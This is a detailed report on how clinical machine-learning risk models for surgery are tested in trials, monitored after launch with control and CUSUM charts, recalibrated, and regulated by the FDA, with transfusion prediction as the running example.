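The hospital ran a telemedicine service called the Anesthesiology Control Tower. Its anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists worked away from the operating rooms, watched live data from ongoing operations and reviewed patients' records. The Periop ORACLE trial tested whether machine learning helped them predict complications better.

In the study described in *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022), software randomly determined for each review whether the clinician would see the models' predictions. The display gave a probability for each complication, such as a 4.5% chance of kidney injury, and listed the facts that contributed most to it. It left out confidence intervals because most clinicians in the design sessions expected to find them overwhelming. After looking at the record, the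 clinician rated the patient's risk of death within 30 days and of kidney injury within seven days on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. Of the patients, 98 died and 450 had a kidney injury.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
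|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, death (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model, kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Clinicians' AUROC, death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Clinicians' AUROC, kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

Kappa measures how far two sets of ratings agree beyond what chance would produce:

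kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa counts close ratings, such as "high" and "very high", as partial agreement.

The clinicians took notice of the predictions, since their ratings moved towards the model's. But they did not become significantly better at telling which patients would die or have a kidney injury.

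### Agreement without better accuracy

Moving towards a model's rating helps only when the model is right and the clinician is wrong. Suppose a clinician and a model each label patients as high or low risk, and they disagree about 100 patients. If each is right for 50 of them, a clinician who adopts the model's label for 60 patients chosen at random will correct about 30 errors and introduce about 30 new ones, so agreement rises but accuracy stays the same. If the model is right for 70 of the 100, doing the same will correct about 42 errors and introduce about 18, a net gain of about 24 correct labels. A clinician who can tell when the model is wrong will gain more than one who chooses at random.

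In a test on past records from 16,891 patients, the trial's models had an AUROC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury. A clinician who copied the model's risk onto the five-point scale should have come close to those figures, because grouping probabilities into five categories usually lowers the AUROC only a little. The assisted clinicians reached only 0.793 for death and 0.734 for kidney injury.

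The models may have performed worse on live patients, as the UCLA mortality model did. The figure for kidney injury is particularly doubtful. An earlier version of that model had an AUROC of 0.80 at the same hospital. The team then retrained it on data from a new record system, in which the rate of kidney injury was 13.3% instead of 6.1%. Such a large change suggests that the way the hospital measured or recorded kidney function also changed. The clinicians may also have overruled the models in the wrong cases. Kappa can't rule this out, because agreement about the low-risk majority can hide disagreement about the few patients who die.

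Fritz and colleagues conclude that machine learning did not improve clinicians' performance, but their results do not support so firm a conclusion. They had defined 0.07 as the smallest increase in AUROC that would matter to patients, and the confidence intervals for both outcomes include increases of that size. For death, the interval also includes a decrease of 0.07. They planned the sample size on the assumption that assisted clinicians would predict as well as the models, but the clinicians did much worse. The same clinicians also did reviews with and without the display, so they could have applied what they learned from the models to patients whose predictions they did not see, which would make the two groups' results more similar.

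A hospital can also use a formula to combine a clinician's estimate with a model's prediction, instead of asking clinicians to do it in their heads. When researchers combined clinicians' estimates with the British Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, the result had an AUROC of 0.92 and classified patients better than the clinicians' estimates alone. However, the clinicians were not blinded to the risk scores, so their estimates may already have reflected them.

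The reviewers in Periop ORACLE only made predictions, and they worked from the records of patients already in surgery, many of whom they had never met. A clinician in a preoperative clinic can examine the patient and makes a narrower decision, such as whether to order a type and screen. Following a recommendation to order a test is also easier than forming a better estimate of the risk of death.

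### TECTONICS

Periop ORACLE took place within a much larger trial, TECTONICS, which tested whether the control tower itself improved patients' outcomes. *Effect of Telemedicine Support for Intraoperative Anaesthesia Care on Postoperative Outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 71,927 operations between July 2019 and January 2023. Each night, a computer randomly assigned every operating room to tower support or usual care for the next day. In the supported rooms, tower staff could send recommendations about the anaesthetic plan and pass on alerts about problems such as high blood sugar.

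The support made no measurable difference. In both groups, 1.8% of patients died within 30 days and 3.2% had respiratory failure. Kidney injury affected 7.0% of supported patients and 7.1% of the others. Delirium in intensive care affected 32.6% and 32.1%, respectively.

This is good evidence that the service, as the hospital ran it, did not prevent many complications, but weak evidence about the models. Tower staff could use the predicted risks to decide which cases to review and to explain a patient's risk to the operating room, but they had a separate measure of patient complexity and chose cases at their discretion. They reviewed only 34% of the supported cases. During Periop ORACLE, they did about half their reviews without seeing the predictions.

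Anaesthetists also often did not follow the advice. The tower contacted operating rooms about alerts for 6.5% of supported patients, and in a sample of these contacts the anaesthetists followed the advice 51% of the time. If that rate held for all the contacts, alerts changed the care of about 3% of supported patients. Even if every such change halved the patient's risk of dying, the death rate in the whole group would fall by less than 2%, assuming these patients were at average risk. The trial could not have detected an effect that small, because its confidence interval runs from a 13% reduction to a 16% increase. The tower also sent recommendations from its case reviews for 27% of supported patients, but King and colleagues did not track how often anaesthetists followed all of these.

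Barnes-Jewish was a hard place to show a benefit. Its preoperative clinic assessed about 90% of patients, its anaesthetists specialised in particular kinds of surgery, and many of them had worked shifts in the tower. They probably applied the same habits to patients in both groups. King and colleagues suggest that a hospital with fewer specialists might gain more from the same service.

### CARES-ML in Singapore

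Interviews can show why clinicians disregard a model, which trial results seldom show. Singapore General Hospital's electronic record includes CARES-ML, a model that predicts death within 30 days and intensive care stays of more than 24 hours. The hospital has run the model for all operations since June 2023, according to its *AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks*. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm* (Thai, 2026) reports interviews in 2025 with 27 nurses and other clinicians who had used it at the hospital's preoperative centre.

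Clinicians considered CARES-ML promising for patients whose risk was unclear but saw little benefit in routine cases. The model gave them a risk but no clear instruction about what to do next. Many regarded using it as a procedural step instead of part of patient care. They also could not see what information the model had used and knew of little evidence that it improved outcomes.

Visible inputs help clinicians notice missing data as well as decide whether to trust a prediction. If blood counts are missing, as they probably were for the TRANSFUSE score in Boston, a nurse who sees "haematocrit: not available" beside the prediction can look up the result or treat the patient as anaemic.

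Nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the result either. Thai describes uncertain roles and a professional hierarchy that left staff without a sense of ownership. For example, a nurse might see a high predicted risk but leave the anaesthetist to decide whether to book an intensive care bed, while the anaesthetist assumes the nurse would have called about anything important. Nobody then acts, even though the model has correctly identified a high-risk patient. Training was also inconsistent, and awkward screens added to the work of each assessment.

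The interviews cannot show how common these problems were. Thai recruited users of the model and asked for their opinions, but did not measure how often a prediction changed a plan. Transfusion models may avoid the first complaint because they can recommend a specific test. But ownership could be just as serious a problem, because surgeons, clinic staff and anaesthetists may all order blood for the same patient.

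A randomised trial called IMAGINATIVE should show whether CARES-ML helps patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care (IMAGINATIVE)* describes a plan to enrol 9,200 people having elective surgery. Clinicians would see the predicted risk for half of them and assess the rest as usual without it. OpenGov Asia reported that the hospital expected results on complications, deaths and the use of intensive care by 2026. However, Tundra Space still listed the trial as not yet recruiting in April 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

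The delay has made the trial harder to run. Staff have seen CARES-ML predictions for more than three years, and the trial would have to hide them for half of the patients. The trial is also small for measuring deaths. At the 1.8% death rate in TECTONICS, each group would have about 83 deaths. If both groups had the same death rate, the confidence interval would run from roughly a 26% reduction in deaths to a 36% increase. Elective patients die less often, which would make the interval wider. The trial has a better chance of detecting an effect on intensive care admissions, which clinicians control directly. It also excludes patients who cannot give consent, some of whom may be at especially high risk.

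### The S-PATH trial

The group that developed S-PATH is testing it in a preoperative clinic at Washington University, where it could affect real blood orders for the first time. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists the study as a stepped-wedge cluster randomised trial with a start date of 28 October 2025. In this design, all groups of clinicians start with usual care and later switch to the new tool in a random order. The table shows an invented example with three groups.

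| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Usual care | S-PATH | S-PATH | S-PATH |
| Group B | Usual care | Usual care | S-PATH | S-PATH |
| Group C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | S-PATH |

All the clinicians eventually get the tool, and researchers can compare groups with and without it during the same months. That comparison is essential because S-PATH is used mostly late in the trial. Suppose testing was already falling, from 50% of patients in the first three months to 48%, 46% and 44% in the later periods, and S-PATH had no effect. The average would be 48.7% for usual care and 45.3% for S-PATH, which looks like a reduction of more than three percentage points. Researchers avoid this error with a model such as:

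log odds of an order = time period + clinician group + *θ* × S-PATH

S-PATH is 1 when the group has the tool and 0 when it does not. The first two terms account for the overall trend and each group's habits, so *θ* is the effect of the tool.

The participants in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-driven Clinical Decision Support for Perioperative Blood Orders (SPATH)* are resident doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who assess patients in the clinic. The planned enrolment of 50 is evidently the number of clinicians, because the outcomes cover all the eligible patients they see. In the usual-care periods, they order blood using the hospital's maximum surgical blood order schedule (MSBOS) and their own judgement.

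The main outcome is how often they order a type and screen at the clinic visit. The trial also records:

- whether the patient has a valid type and screen when surgery starts;
- red cell transfusions during surgery, including those given to patients without a valid type and screen;
- use of emergency blood;
- transfusion reactions;
- how often clinicians open the predictions and accept the recommendations;
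- costs.

The main outcome could improve without any saving. If clinic staff order fewer tests but an anaesthetist or surgeon orders the missing ones on the morning of the operation, the laboratory does the same work under more time pressure. Checking whether patients have a valid test at the start of surgery will show if this is happening.

Acceptance rates are more informative when researchers report advice to test separately from advice not to test. Suppose S-PATH would not flag 2,800 of the 5,500 patients tested each year in the earlier example. If clinicians order all 3,250 tests it recommends but skip only half of the 2,800 it advises against, they will do 4,650 tests. That saves 850 tests instead of the possible 2,250, although the clinicians have followed the advice for 86% of patients. Such partial compliance is realistic, since clinicians at the Ohio and Florida hospitals cancelled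 only 11% of the orders that triggered an alert.

The trial excludes pregnant patients, so it will not show how S-PATH performs for caesareans. It also excludes patients who have, or once had, antibodies to red cells, which is sensible because they need early testing whatever their predicted risk. But patients with undiscovered antibodies can still be in the trial, and they have the most to lose if clinicians wrongly decide not to test.

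Harm of this kind will be hard to measure. Suppose each arm had 10,000 patients, and red cells were given without a valid type and screen to 9 patients in usual care and 6 with S-PATH. Those figures would be compatible with S-PATH reducing the risk by three-quarters or nearly doubling it, even ignoring the extra uncertainty from grouping patients by clinician. A clear reduction in testing with no obvious harm would still be useful, but a hospital that adopted S-PATH would need to keep counting transfusions given without a valid type and screen.

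The investigators planned to finish collecting data on the main outcome on 1 December 2026 and to complete the study in January 2027. They had not published results by early December.

### Over-reliance and alert fatigue

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when the clinician's own information should have led to a different decision. The rise in agreement in Periop ORACLE shows that predictions influence clinicians. The neurosurgeons described earlier were also influenced, giving a hypothetical patient a much lower chance of survival after seeing published risk estimates. Neither finding shows how often a wrong prediction replaced a correct judgement. To measure that, researchers need an experiment in which clinicians rate the same cases before and after seeing predictions, including some the researchers know to be wrong. For a transfusion model, a good test case would be a patient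 with a low predicted risk and a tumour around the vena cava.

Underestimates of transfusion need are harder to catch than overestimates. The blood bank may question a large request, but if a clinician accepts an underestimate and orders no blood, there is no request to question, and the error may go unnoticed until the patient bleeds.

General-purpose language models make over-reliance harder to study. A clinician can describe a patient to a chatbot and ask how much blood to prepare. The chatbot may reply with fluent advice to crossmatch two units but give no probability, so nobody can check its calibration. A hospital could instead ask for a probability for each of several thousand past patients and compare the answers with what happened. It would have to record the exact model version and question wording, because the results may not hold if either changes.

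The opposite problem is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts start to dismiss all of them, including the important ones. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, the report of a pilot trial for TECTONICS, cites earlier findings that alert fatigue reduces the benefit of decision support during surgery. The control tower was partly meant to solve this, since its staff could silence unhelpful alerts before they reached the operating room. But that requires at least an anaesthetist and a coordinator on duty, and few hospitals would pay for them just to filter alerts about blood.

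Transfusion models are prone to this problem because they flag so many patients who turn out not to need blood. A clinic doctor who sees eight patients a day at the hospital in the example would get two or three flags a day. Only about one flag in 23, or one every nine working days, would be for a patient who goes on to need red cells, and the doctor would probably not hear about the transfusion. If the doctor had to close a window for each flag, the flags would soon seem like a nuisance, even though the model was working as intended. A recommended order that is already ticked in the patient's order form would interrupt less, but the doctor might sign it without thinking.

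*General improvements versus interruptive or non-interruptive alerts in the blood order set* (2023) is the protocol for a randomised trial that compares three forms of decision support in the electronic record. The trial aims to bring more red cell transfusions into line with guidelines. An alert that interrupts clinicians is hard to miss but adds to alert fatigue, while a message in the margin is easy to overlook.

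Some hospitals avoid interrupting surgery with alerts. In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center introduced an alert for orders of red cells or plasma that do not meet its criteria. The alert shows the patient's haemoglobin and recommends either ordering the blood or waiting. According to the centre's *Optimizing Ordering Blood and Blood Products* (2020), it does not appear for anyone logged in to a perioperative area, so that it will not disrupt work in the operating room. This exemption is reasonable when a patient is bleeding fast, but it also removes the check when a patient is stable with a haemoglobin of 9 g/dL and the anaesthetist has a unit of blood at hand.

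## Monitoring a model in use

Clinicians will not reliably notice when a model's predictions go wrong. About once every nine working days, the clinic doctor in the previous section flags a patient who goes on to need red cells. That is far too few patients for the doctor to tell whether predicted risks are a third too high, so the hospital has to check the model against its own records. These checks can reveal a broken laboratory feed within a day, but they may take months to distinguish a slow fall in transfusion rates from chance.

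### The silent run

Monitoring starts with a silent run, in which a model makes predictions on live data but clinicians don't see them. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-week silent run of 12 models at Stanford. When a doctor ordered a blood test, the models predicted whether its results would be abnormal. All 12 had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live data than on past records. The haemoglobin model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

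The past records ended in 2021 and the silent run took place in 2023, so drift may explain some of the difference. Corbin and colleagues also suspect that some data in the research database were not yet available when the doctor placed the order, and that their mapping between the two databases was imperfect. They recommend using the live results to decide whether to launch a model.

During the silent run, the hospital should store each prediction with its inputs, the time, the model version and the advice that clinicians would have seen. At Stanford, a separate program later adds the outcome to each stored prediction. The silent run is the last period before the model can affect treatment, so it gives the cleanest measure of local calibration. The example hospital, which performs 10,000 operations and transfuses 150 patients a year, would need about five months to record 64 transfused patients,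 enough for a rough check of the average risk.

### Daily, weekly and later checks

After launch, the hospital should check the model's inputs every day by counting missing values, looking for results in the wrong units and recording the share of patients who received a prediction. Suppose it operates on 40 patients a day and the haematocrit is normally missing for four of them. Chance alone would rarely push that number to ten, so staff should call the laboratory on any day when ten or more results are missing. If a feed fails completely, all 40 results will be missing and the fault will be obvious by evening.

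Monitoring should also cover patients without a prediction, because they are unlikely to be typical. An emergency patient may reach the operating room before the program has run, and a new operation may have no matching procedure code.

A hospital can check predictions weekly by tracking the average predicted risk and the share of patients flagged. The example hospital expects about 65 flags in a week with 200 operations, and random variation alone would almost always leave the number between 45 and 85. A change large enough to move the number outside that range would take far longer to detect from outcomes, because only about three patients a week receive blood. A change in predictions is not necessarily a fault. The average predicted risk should rise if the hospital opens a heart surgery unit.

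Outcomes come last. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio:

observed-to-expected ratio = patients transfused ÷ sum of all patients' predicted risks

A ratio of 0.8 means that 20% fewer patients received blood than the model predicted. The hospital also needs a calibration curve and the sensitivity at the threshold it uses. Both take a long time to estimate precisely. Even after a year with 150 transfused patients, a sensitivity of 96% has a 95% confidence interval from about 92% to 98%.

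Transfusion models have an advantage in monitoring because the outcome is known by the end of the operation. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests also tracking how well it predicts survival to five days, as an early warning.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

All of these measures vary by chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that clinicians often check average performance by hand and only sporadically, so patients may be harmed before anyone detects a decline. A control chart makes the check routine by plotting a measure over time, with limits that chance variation should seldom cross.

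For a monthly count of transfused patients, the usual limits are three standard errors either side of the expected number *E*:

limits = *E* ± 3√*E*

At the example hospital, *E* is 12.5 a month and the limits are 1.9 and 23.1. The chart therefore signals an increase only when at least 24 patients receive blood in a month, almost twice the expected number. If the true rate rose by half, the count would have only about a one in seven chance of crossing the upper limit in any given month.

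A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects smaller changes by adding up evidence across patients. The simplest version keeps a running total of observed minus expected events. The total rises by 0.98 when a patient with a predicted risk of 2% receives blood and falls by 0.02 when such a patient does not. This version shows the trend but has no limit that triggers an alarm.

The more formal version tests whether the true odds are *R* times the predicted odds. For a patient with predicted risk *p*, the chart adds a weight *W*, and it never falls below zero:

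*W* = ln[*R* ÷ (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] if the patient receives blood

*W* = ln[1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] if not

new total = max(0, old total + *W*)

A hospital needs two charts, one for predictions that are too low and one for predictions that are too high.

| Patient | Weight if testing for doubled odds | Weight if testing for halved odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% risk, transfused | +0.67 | −0.68 |
| 2% risk, not transfused | −0.02 | +0.01 |
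| 10% risk, transfused | +0.60 | −0.64 |
| 10% risk, not transfused | −0.10 | +0.05 |

On the chart for doubled odds, about 34 untransfused patients at 2% risk offset the rise in the total from one transfused patient. If the predictions are right, there are 49 untransfused patients for each one transfused, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the true odds are twice as high as predicted, there are only about 25, and the total climbs until it crosses the limit.

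A lower limit on a CUSUM chart detects a real increase sooner but gives more false alarms. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, simulated charts for newborn babies in poor condition, using a baseline rate of 0.6% and testing for a 50% increase in the odds. With a limit of 1.5, the chart detected a real increase after an average of 1,300 births and gave a false alarm every 4,420. With a limit of 1, it detected the increase after 710 births and gave a false alarm every 1,730.

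These run lengths depend mainly on the number of events. At a transfusion rate of 1.5%, the higher limit would detect a 50% increase after roughly 520 operations, or less than three weeks at the example hospital. But it would give five or six false alarms a year, so most hospitals would want an even higher limit and have to accept slower detection.

Sibanda and Sibanda also applied the lower limit to a year of real births in Bristol. For first-time mothers, there were two alarms in 1,966 births. About one false alarm would be expected in that many births, so the alarms alone are weak evidence of a problem. Across all mothers, 27 babies were in poor condition compared with an expected 18, which is slightly stronger evidence.

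*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes a practical way to set the chart's limit. For a transfusion model, the hospital would take a year's patients, assume that their predicted risks are correct and use those risks to simulate each patient's outcome at random. It would repeat this many thousands of times and record the chart's highest point in each simulated year. If it chose a limit that only 5% of those peaks exceeded, the chance of a false alarm would be 5% a year.

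### How many transfusions it takes

No chart can get around a shortage of events. The standard error of a count is about the square root of the expected number, so a proportional departure *d* equals two standard errors when:

expected events = (2 ÷ *d*)²

| Departure from expected count | Expected transfused patients needed | Operations at a 2% rate | Time at the example hospital (1.5% rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
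| 50% | 16 | 800 | 5–6 weeks |
| 25% | 64 | 3,200 | 5 months |
| 10% | 400 | 20,000 | 2 years 8 months |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because if the true departure is 25%, the observed count will differ from the expected count by less than two standard errors about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that departure, the hospital needs about 130 expected transfused patients, or more than ten months of operations.

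The median hospital in the S-PATH study, with 31,519 operations a year, would reach 64 transfused patients in about seven weeks. A hospital with 3,000 operations a year and a transfusion rate of 0.6% has 18 transfused patients a year and would need three and a half years to reach 64. Its surgeons and transfusion policy might have changed by then. In Hubig and colleagues' simulations, charts for the smallest hospitals usually missed a real deterioration within the year.

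Rare procedures pose the same difficulty at large hospitals. *Development and Validation of a Risk Model to Predict Intraoperative Blood Transfusion* reports that 25 of 261 patients having a liver resection received red cells. At that rate, a hospital with 50 liver resections a year would need about 13 years to reach 64 transfused patients.

Small hospitals can still check inputs and predictions, because those checks do not depend on transfusions. To check outcomes, they can pool results with other hospitals that use the same model. Ten hospitals with 18 transfused patients a year each would together reach 64 transfused patients in about four months. The pooled total could hide a fault at one hospital, so staff would also need to investigate individual cases, especially those of patients who received blood without a type and screen.

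### Measures to watch together

A model can appear successful because testing has fallen, even if more patients are bleeding without blood ready for them. Failing to crossmatch can also delay surgery, according to *Efficiency of Blood Utilization in Elective Neurosurgery Patients*. The hospital should therefore report measures of waste and of danger to patients together.

| Measure | Definition | Error it can reveal |
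|---|---|---|
| Transfused without a valid sample | Patients given red cells during surgery who had no valid type and screen when it began | Predicted risks too low, threshold too high, or staff not ordering a recommended test |
| Emergency release | Patients given red cells before the laboratory had finished compatibility testing | Too little preparation for patients who bleed fast |
| Crossmatch-to-transfusion ratio | Units crossmatched ÷ units transfused | Predicted risks too high, or threshold too low for reserving blood |
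| Wastage | Units discarded ÷ units issued | Too many units sent to theatre, or poor handling |
| Haemoglobin before transfusion | Share of transfusions with a result in the previous 90 minutes, and share given to stable patients above the agreed haemoglobin threshold | Over-transfusion, or too little information to judge it |
| Overrides | Share of recommendations that clinicians reject, counted separately for advice to test and advice not to test | Missing inputs, distrust of the model or, if overrides almost never occur, possible over-reliance |

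Each measure can mislead without the others. Henry Boral introduced the crossmatch-to-transfusion ratio in 1975, according to *Blood Product Management*, and the American Association of Blood Banks recommends a maximum of 2 for surgical patients. *Arranging blood for elective thyroid surgeries* cites a similar British guideline. A hospital can lower the ratio by crossmatching fewer units, but also by giving unnecessary blood. The Ethiopian hospital in *The practice of blood cross-match request and transfusion in surgical patients* had a ratio of 2.8. It could have reached 2 by crossmatching 217 fewer units or by transfusing 109 more, and only the haemoglobin results would show which had happened.

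Emergency release is too rare to track on a chart. At the rate the Ohio and Florida hospitals reported after introducing their MSBOS, the example hospital would have about one case a year, so a year without any is only weak reassurance. Staff should review every case individually, checking what the model predicted, whether its inputs were complete, what the clinician ordered and how long the blood took to arrive. A trauma patient who arrives bleeding may need emergency blood no matter how good the model is.

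A hospital can learn more from overrides if it links them to outcomes. When clinicians test patients against the model's advice and some of those patients later need blood, the clinicians' reasons for testing may point to something the model lacks.

### When treatment follows the advice

When clinicians act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes used to judge the model. The problem is small if the model only recommends a type and screen, because the test does not affect how much a patient bleeds. It is larger if clinicians respond to a high-risk prediction by giving tranexamic acid or having crossmatched units in theatre.

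The most reliable solution is to withhold the model's advice from clinicians for a randomly chosen group of patients, but still record its predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk of transfusion, and flagged patients normally receive tranexamic acid. If 20% of patients receive blood when the advice is withheld and 14.6% do when it is given, the predictions are accurate and acting on them reduces transfusions. If 14.6% of both groups receive blood, the model overestimates risk.

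Collecting enough data from such a group can take a long time. If the example hospital withheld advice for 10% of its patients, only about 15 patients in that group would need blood each year, and reaching 64 would take more than four years. Withholding advice for half the patients would shorten this to about ten months, but more patients would lose any benefit the model offers.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) study this trade-off for models that hospitals retrain on the patients without advice. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost need not grow faster than the number of patients to the power of two-thirds. At that rate, eight times as many patients would mean about four times the total cost, or half the cost per patient. This favours sharing one group of patients without advice among several similar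 hospitals.

The ethical objection to a hold-out set is that doctors should use whatever helps the patient in front of them. In a trial, doctors can justify withholding a treatment because nobody yet knows whether it works, but that justification doesn't apply once a model has proved useful. Patients in the hold-out set also lose the benefit for the sake of others, usually without being asked. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, take this objection seriously, but reply that a model which nobody can safely update becomes less accurate for everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further, arguing that not having a hold-out set is often the less ethical choice.

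Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients and bias the result. Chislett and colleagues see some advantages in choosing whole hospitals or areas at random, because patients in the same place then receive the same care. For blood orders, a hospital could choose clinic teams at random instead.

Whether it is acceptable to withhold a model's advice depends on what could happen to the patient. Chislett and colleagues think it is defensible for a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the next year. They reject it, even with consent, for a sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could quickly kill someone. Advice about a type and screen falls between the two. A haemorrhage can kill within minutes, but patients without the advice would still have the MSBOS and their clinician's judgement. Withholding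 S-PATH's advice seems reasonable until a trial shows that it improves on that care. The hospital should still test everyone with known antibodies.

A less intrusive option is to record what clinicians did in response to each prediction. Chislett and colleagues doubt that this is enough for most models, because nobody can say how much a EuroSCORE II result influenced a decision to operate. A model's influence on blood orders is easier to trace. The record can show both the recommended order and the one placed, but not whether an anaesthetist gave a unit because it was already in the room.

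Statistical adjustment avoids withholding anything, but its assumptions are hard to check. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) applies a CUSUM chart only to patients who did not receive extra treatment. This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, clinicians' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the outcome without that treatment. If the choice is biased but the bias stays constant, the chart can still detect a change in risk. However, a hospital should not recalibrate the model on the untreated patients, because they give the wrong level of risk.

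The method also needs some untreated patients at every level of risk. In simulations where the change mainly affected high-risk patients, the alarm came much later if clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. A hospital that gave tranexamic acid to every high-risk patient would have the same problem.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues used past data from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco to test their chart on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm came in late 2020, although the chart had started to rise in May. By then the department had changed its anti-sickness drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. The chart could not show which of these changes caused the alarm, and the alarm could also have been false, because the chance of a false alarm was 20%.

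### When to recalibrate, pause or return to the MSBOS

A hospital should decide how it will respond to alarms before the first one occurs, when nobody is under pressure to defend the model. Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data first. If the data are correct, staff can look for changes in patients, surgery or transfusion policy. The limits below suit the example hospital, where 6 transfused patients a year are expected to lack a valid sample if clinicians follow the model.

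| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A laboratory feed fails, units change, or ten or more of 40 patients lack a haematocrit | Hide the affected predictions that day and use the MSBOS for those patients |
| Observed-to-expected ratio below 0.75 or above 1.25, with at least 64 expected transfused patients | Find the cause, recalibrate if the change is likely to last, and choose the threshold again |
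| Five or more patients transfused without a valid sample in three months | Pause advice against testing and review each case |
| A death or serious injury after the model advised against a test | Pause the model for that type of operation until the review is complete |
| Poor ranking, or errors that persist after recalibration | Return to the MSBOS and rebuild or retire the model |

The third limit has about a 2% chance of a false alarm in any three months. It is stricter than waiting for 64 expected transfusions because missing a patient is more dangerous than doing an unneeded test. During the pause, clinicians can test every patient that either the model or the MSBOS would flag.

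Before recalibrating, staff should rule out treatments that the model prompted, such as tranexamic acid, as the cause of the apparent miscalibration. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that excessive retraining can destabilise a model, while infrequent updates let its performance decay. Monthly recalibration at the example hospital would mostly respond to chance variation. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that simple updates often work well in medicine because data accumulate slowly.

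Returning to the MSBOS is safe only if someone has kept it up to date. Updating it should take little extra work at a hospital that uses S-PATH, because the model and the schedule use the same procedure-specific transfusion rates.

### Repeated local validation

External validation shows how a model performed at particular hospitals during a particular period, so Lou and colleagues recommend local testing even for S-PATH. That test is worth repeating because calibration changes over time. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that hospitals should report these changes, including how long any period of poor calibration lasted and how bad it was, instead of publishing a single calibration curve.

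*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example of how a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another. Five kidney disease models had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on data from their original source, but 0.48 to 0.58 on another set of patients, about as good as guessing. The paper presents this as a stress test, since the second dataset lacked 7 of the 24 inputs. It also cites a more realistic case, where a large health system had to recalibrate a malnutrition model after putting it into use.

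Repeated validation takes staff time and leads to more false alarms, and evidence that it improves care is limited. Feng, Phillips and colleagues found very few studies of how well continuous monitoring works for medical AI, and most of those used simulations or data from a single private source. An external validation is also far more precise than anything a small hospital can do alone. It therefore makes sense to choose a model that has performed well at many hospitals, then use local checks to find out whether it still works.

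Some teams have published results for their surgical models from patients treated after the models were built. The live results for the UCLA mortality model are one example, but a single AUROC for more than two and a half years could hide a decline in the final months. A transfusion model for liver transplants was tested on far fewer patients. *Machine Learning for the Prediction of Red Blood Cell Transfusion* reports an accuracy of 76.9% in 31 new patients, but the nine errors it describes would give that accuracy only with 39 patients. In one of those errors, the model predicted no need for blood in a patient who lost about two litres in an accidental haemorrhage.

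## Who is responsible for checking: regulators, makers and hospitals

The country and how its regulators classify the model determine whether anyone is legally obliged to carry out the checks in the previous section. Suppose the example hospital is in the United States and installs S-PATH in its record system, which shows preoperative clinic staff a predicted risk and a recommendation for or against a type and screen. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic record systems. Both federal agencies relaxed their rules in 2026.

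### When the FDA treats a model as a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The criteria concern what the software does, not who wrote it, so they apply equally to commercial products, free models and models that hospitals build themselves.

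| To escape device rules, software must | S-PATH in a preoperative clinic | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Passes, because a haematocrit in the record is a single result | The Hypotension Prediction Index, which analyses the arterial pressure wave |
| Use medical information of accepted relevance | Probably passes | A model that adds genetic data of unproven relevance |
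| Support a professional's decision without directing it | Doubtful, because it gives one recommendation | Software that places the order itself |
| Let the professional review the basis for the advice | Depends on what the screen shows | Advice during a haemorrhage, when nobody has time to review it |

The third row is in doubt because the FDA considers a specific "output or directive" to be more than support. Its 2022 guidance said the same of risk scores for a specific disease. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the agency deleted that statement in January and now uses enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules. The agency can withdraw this concession later.

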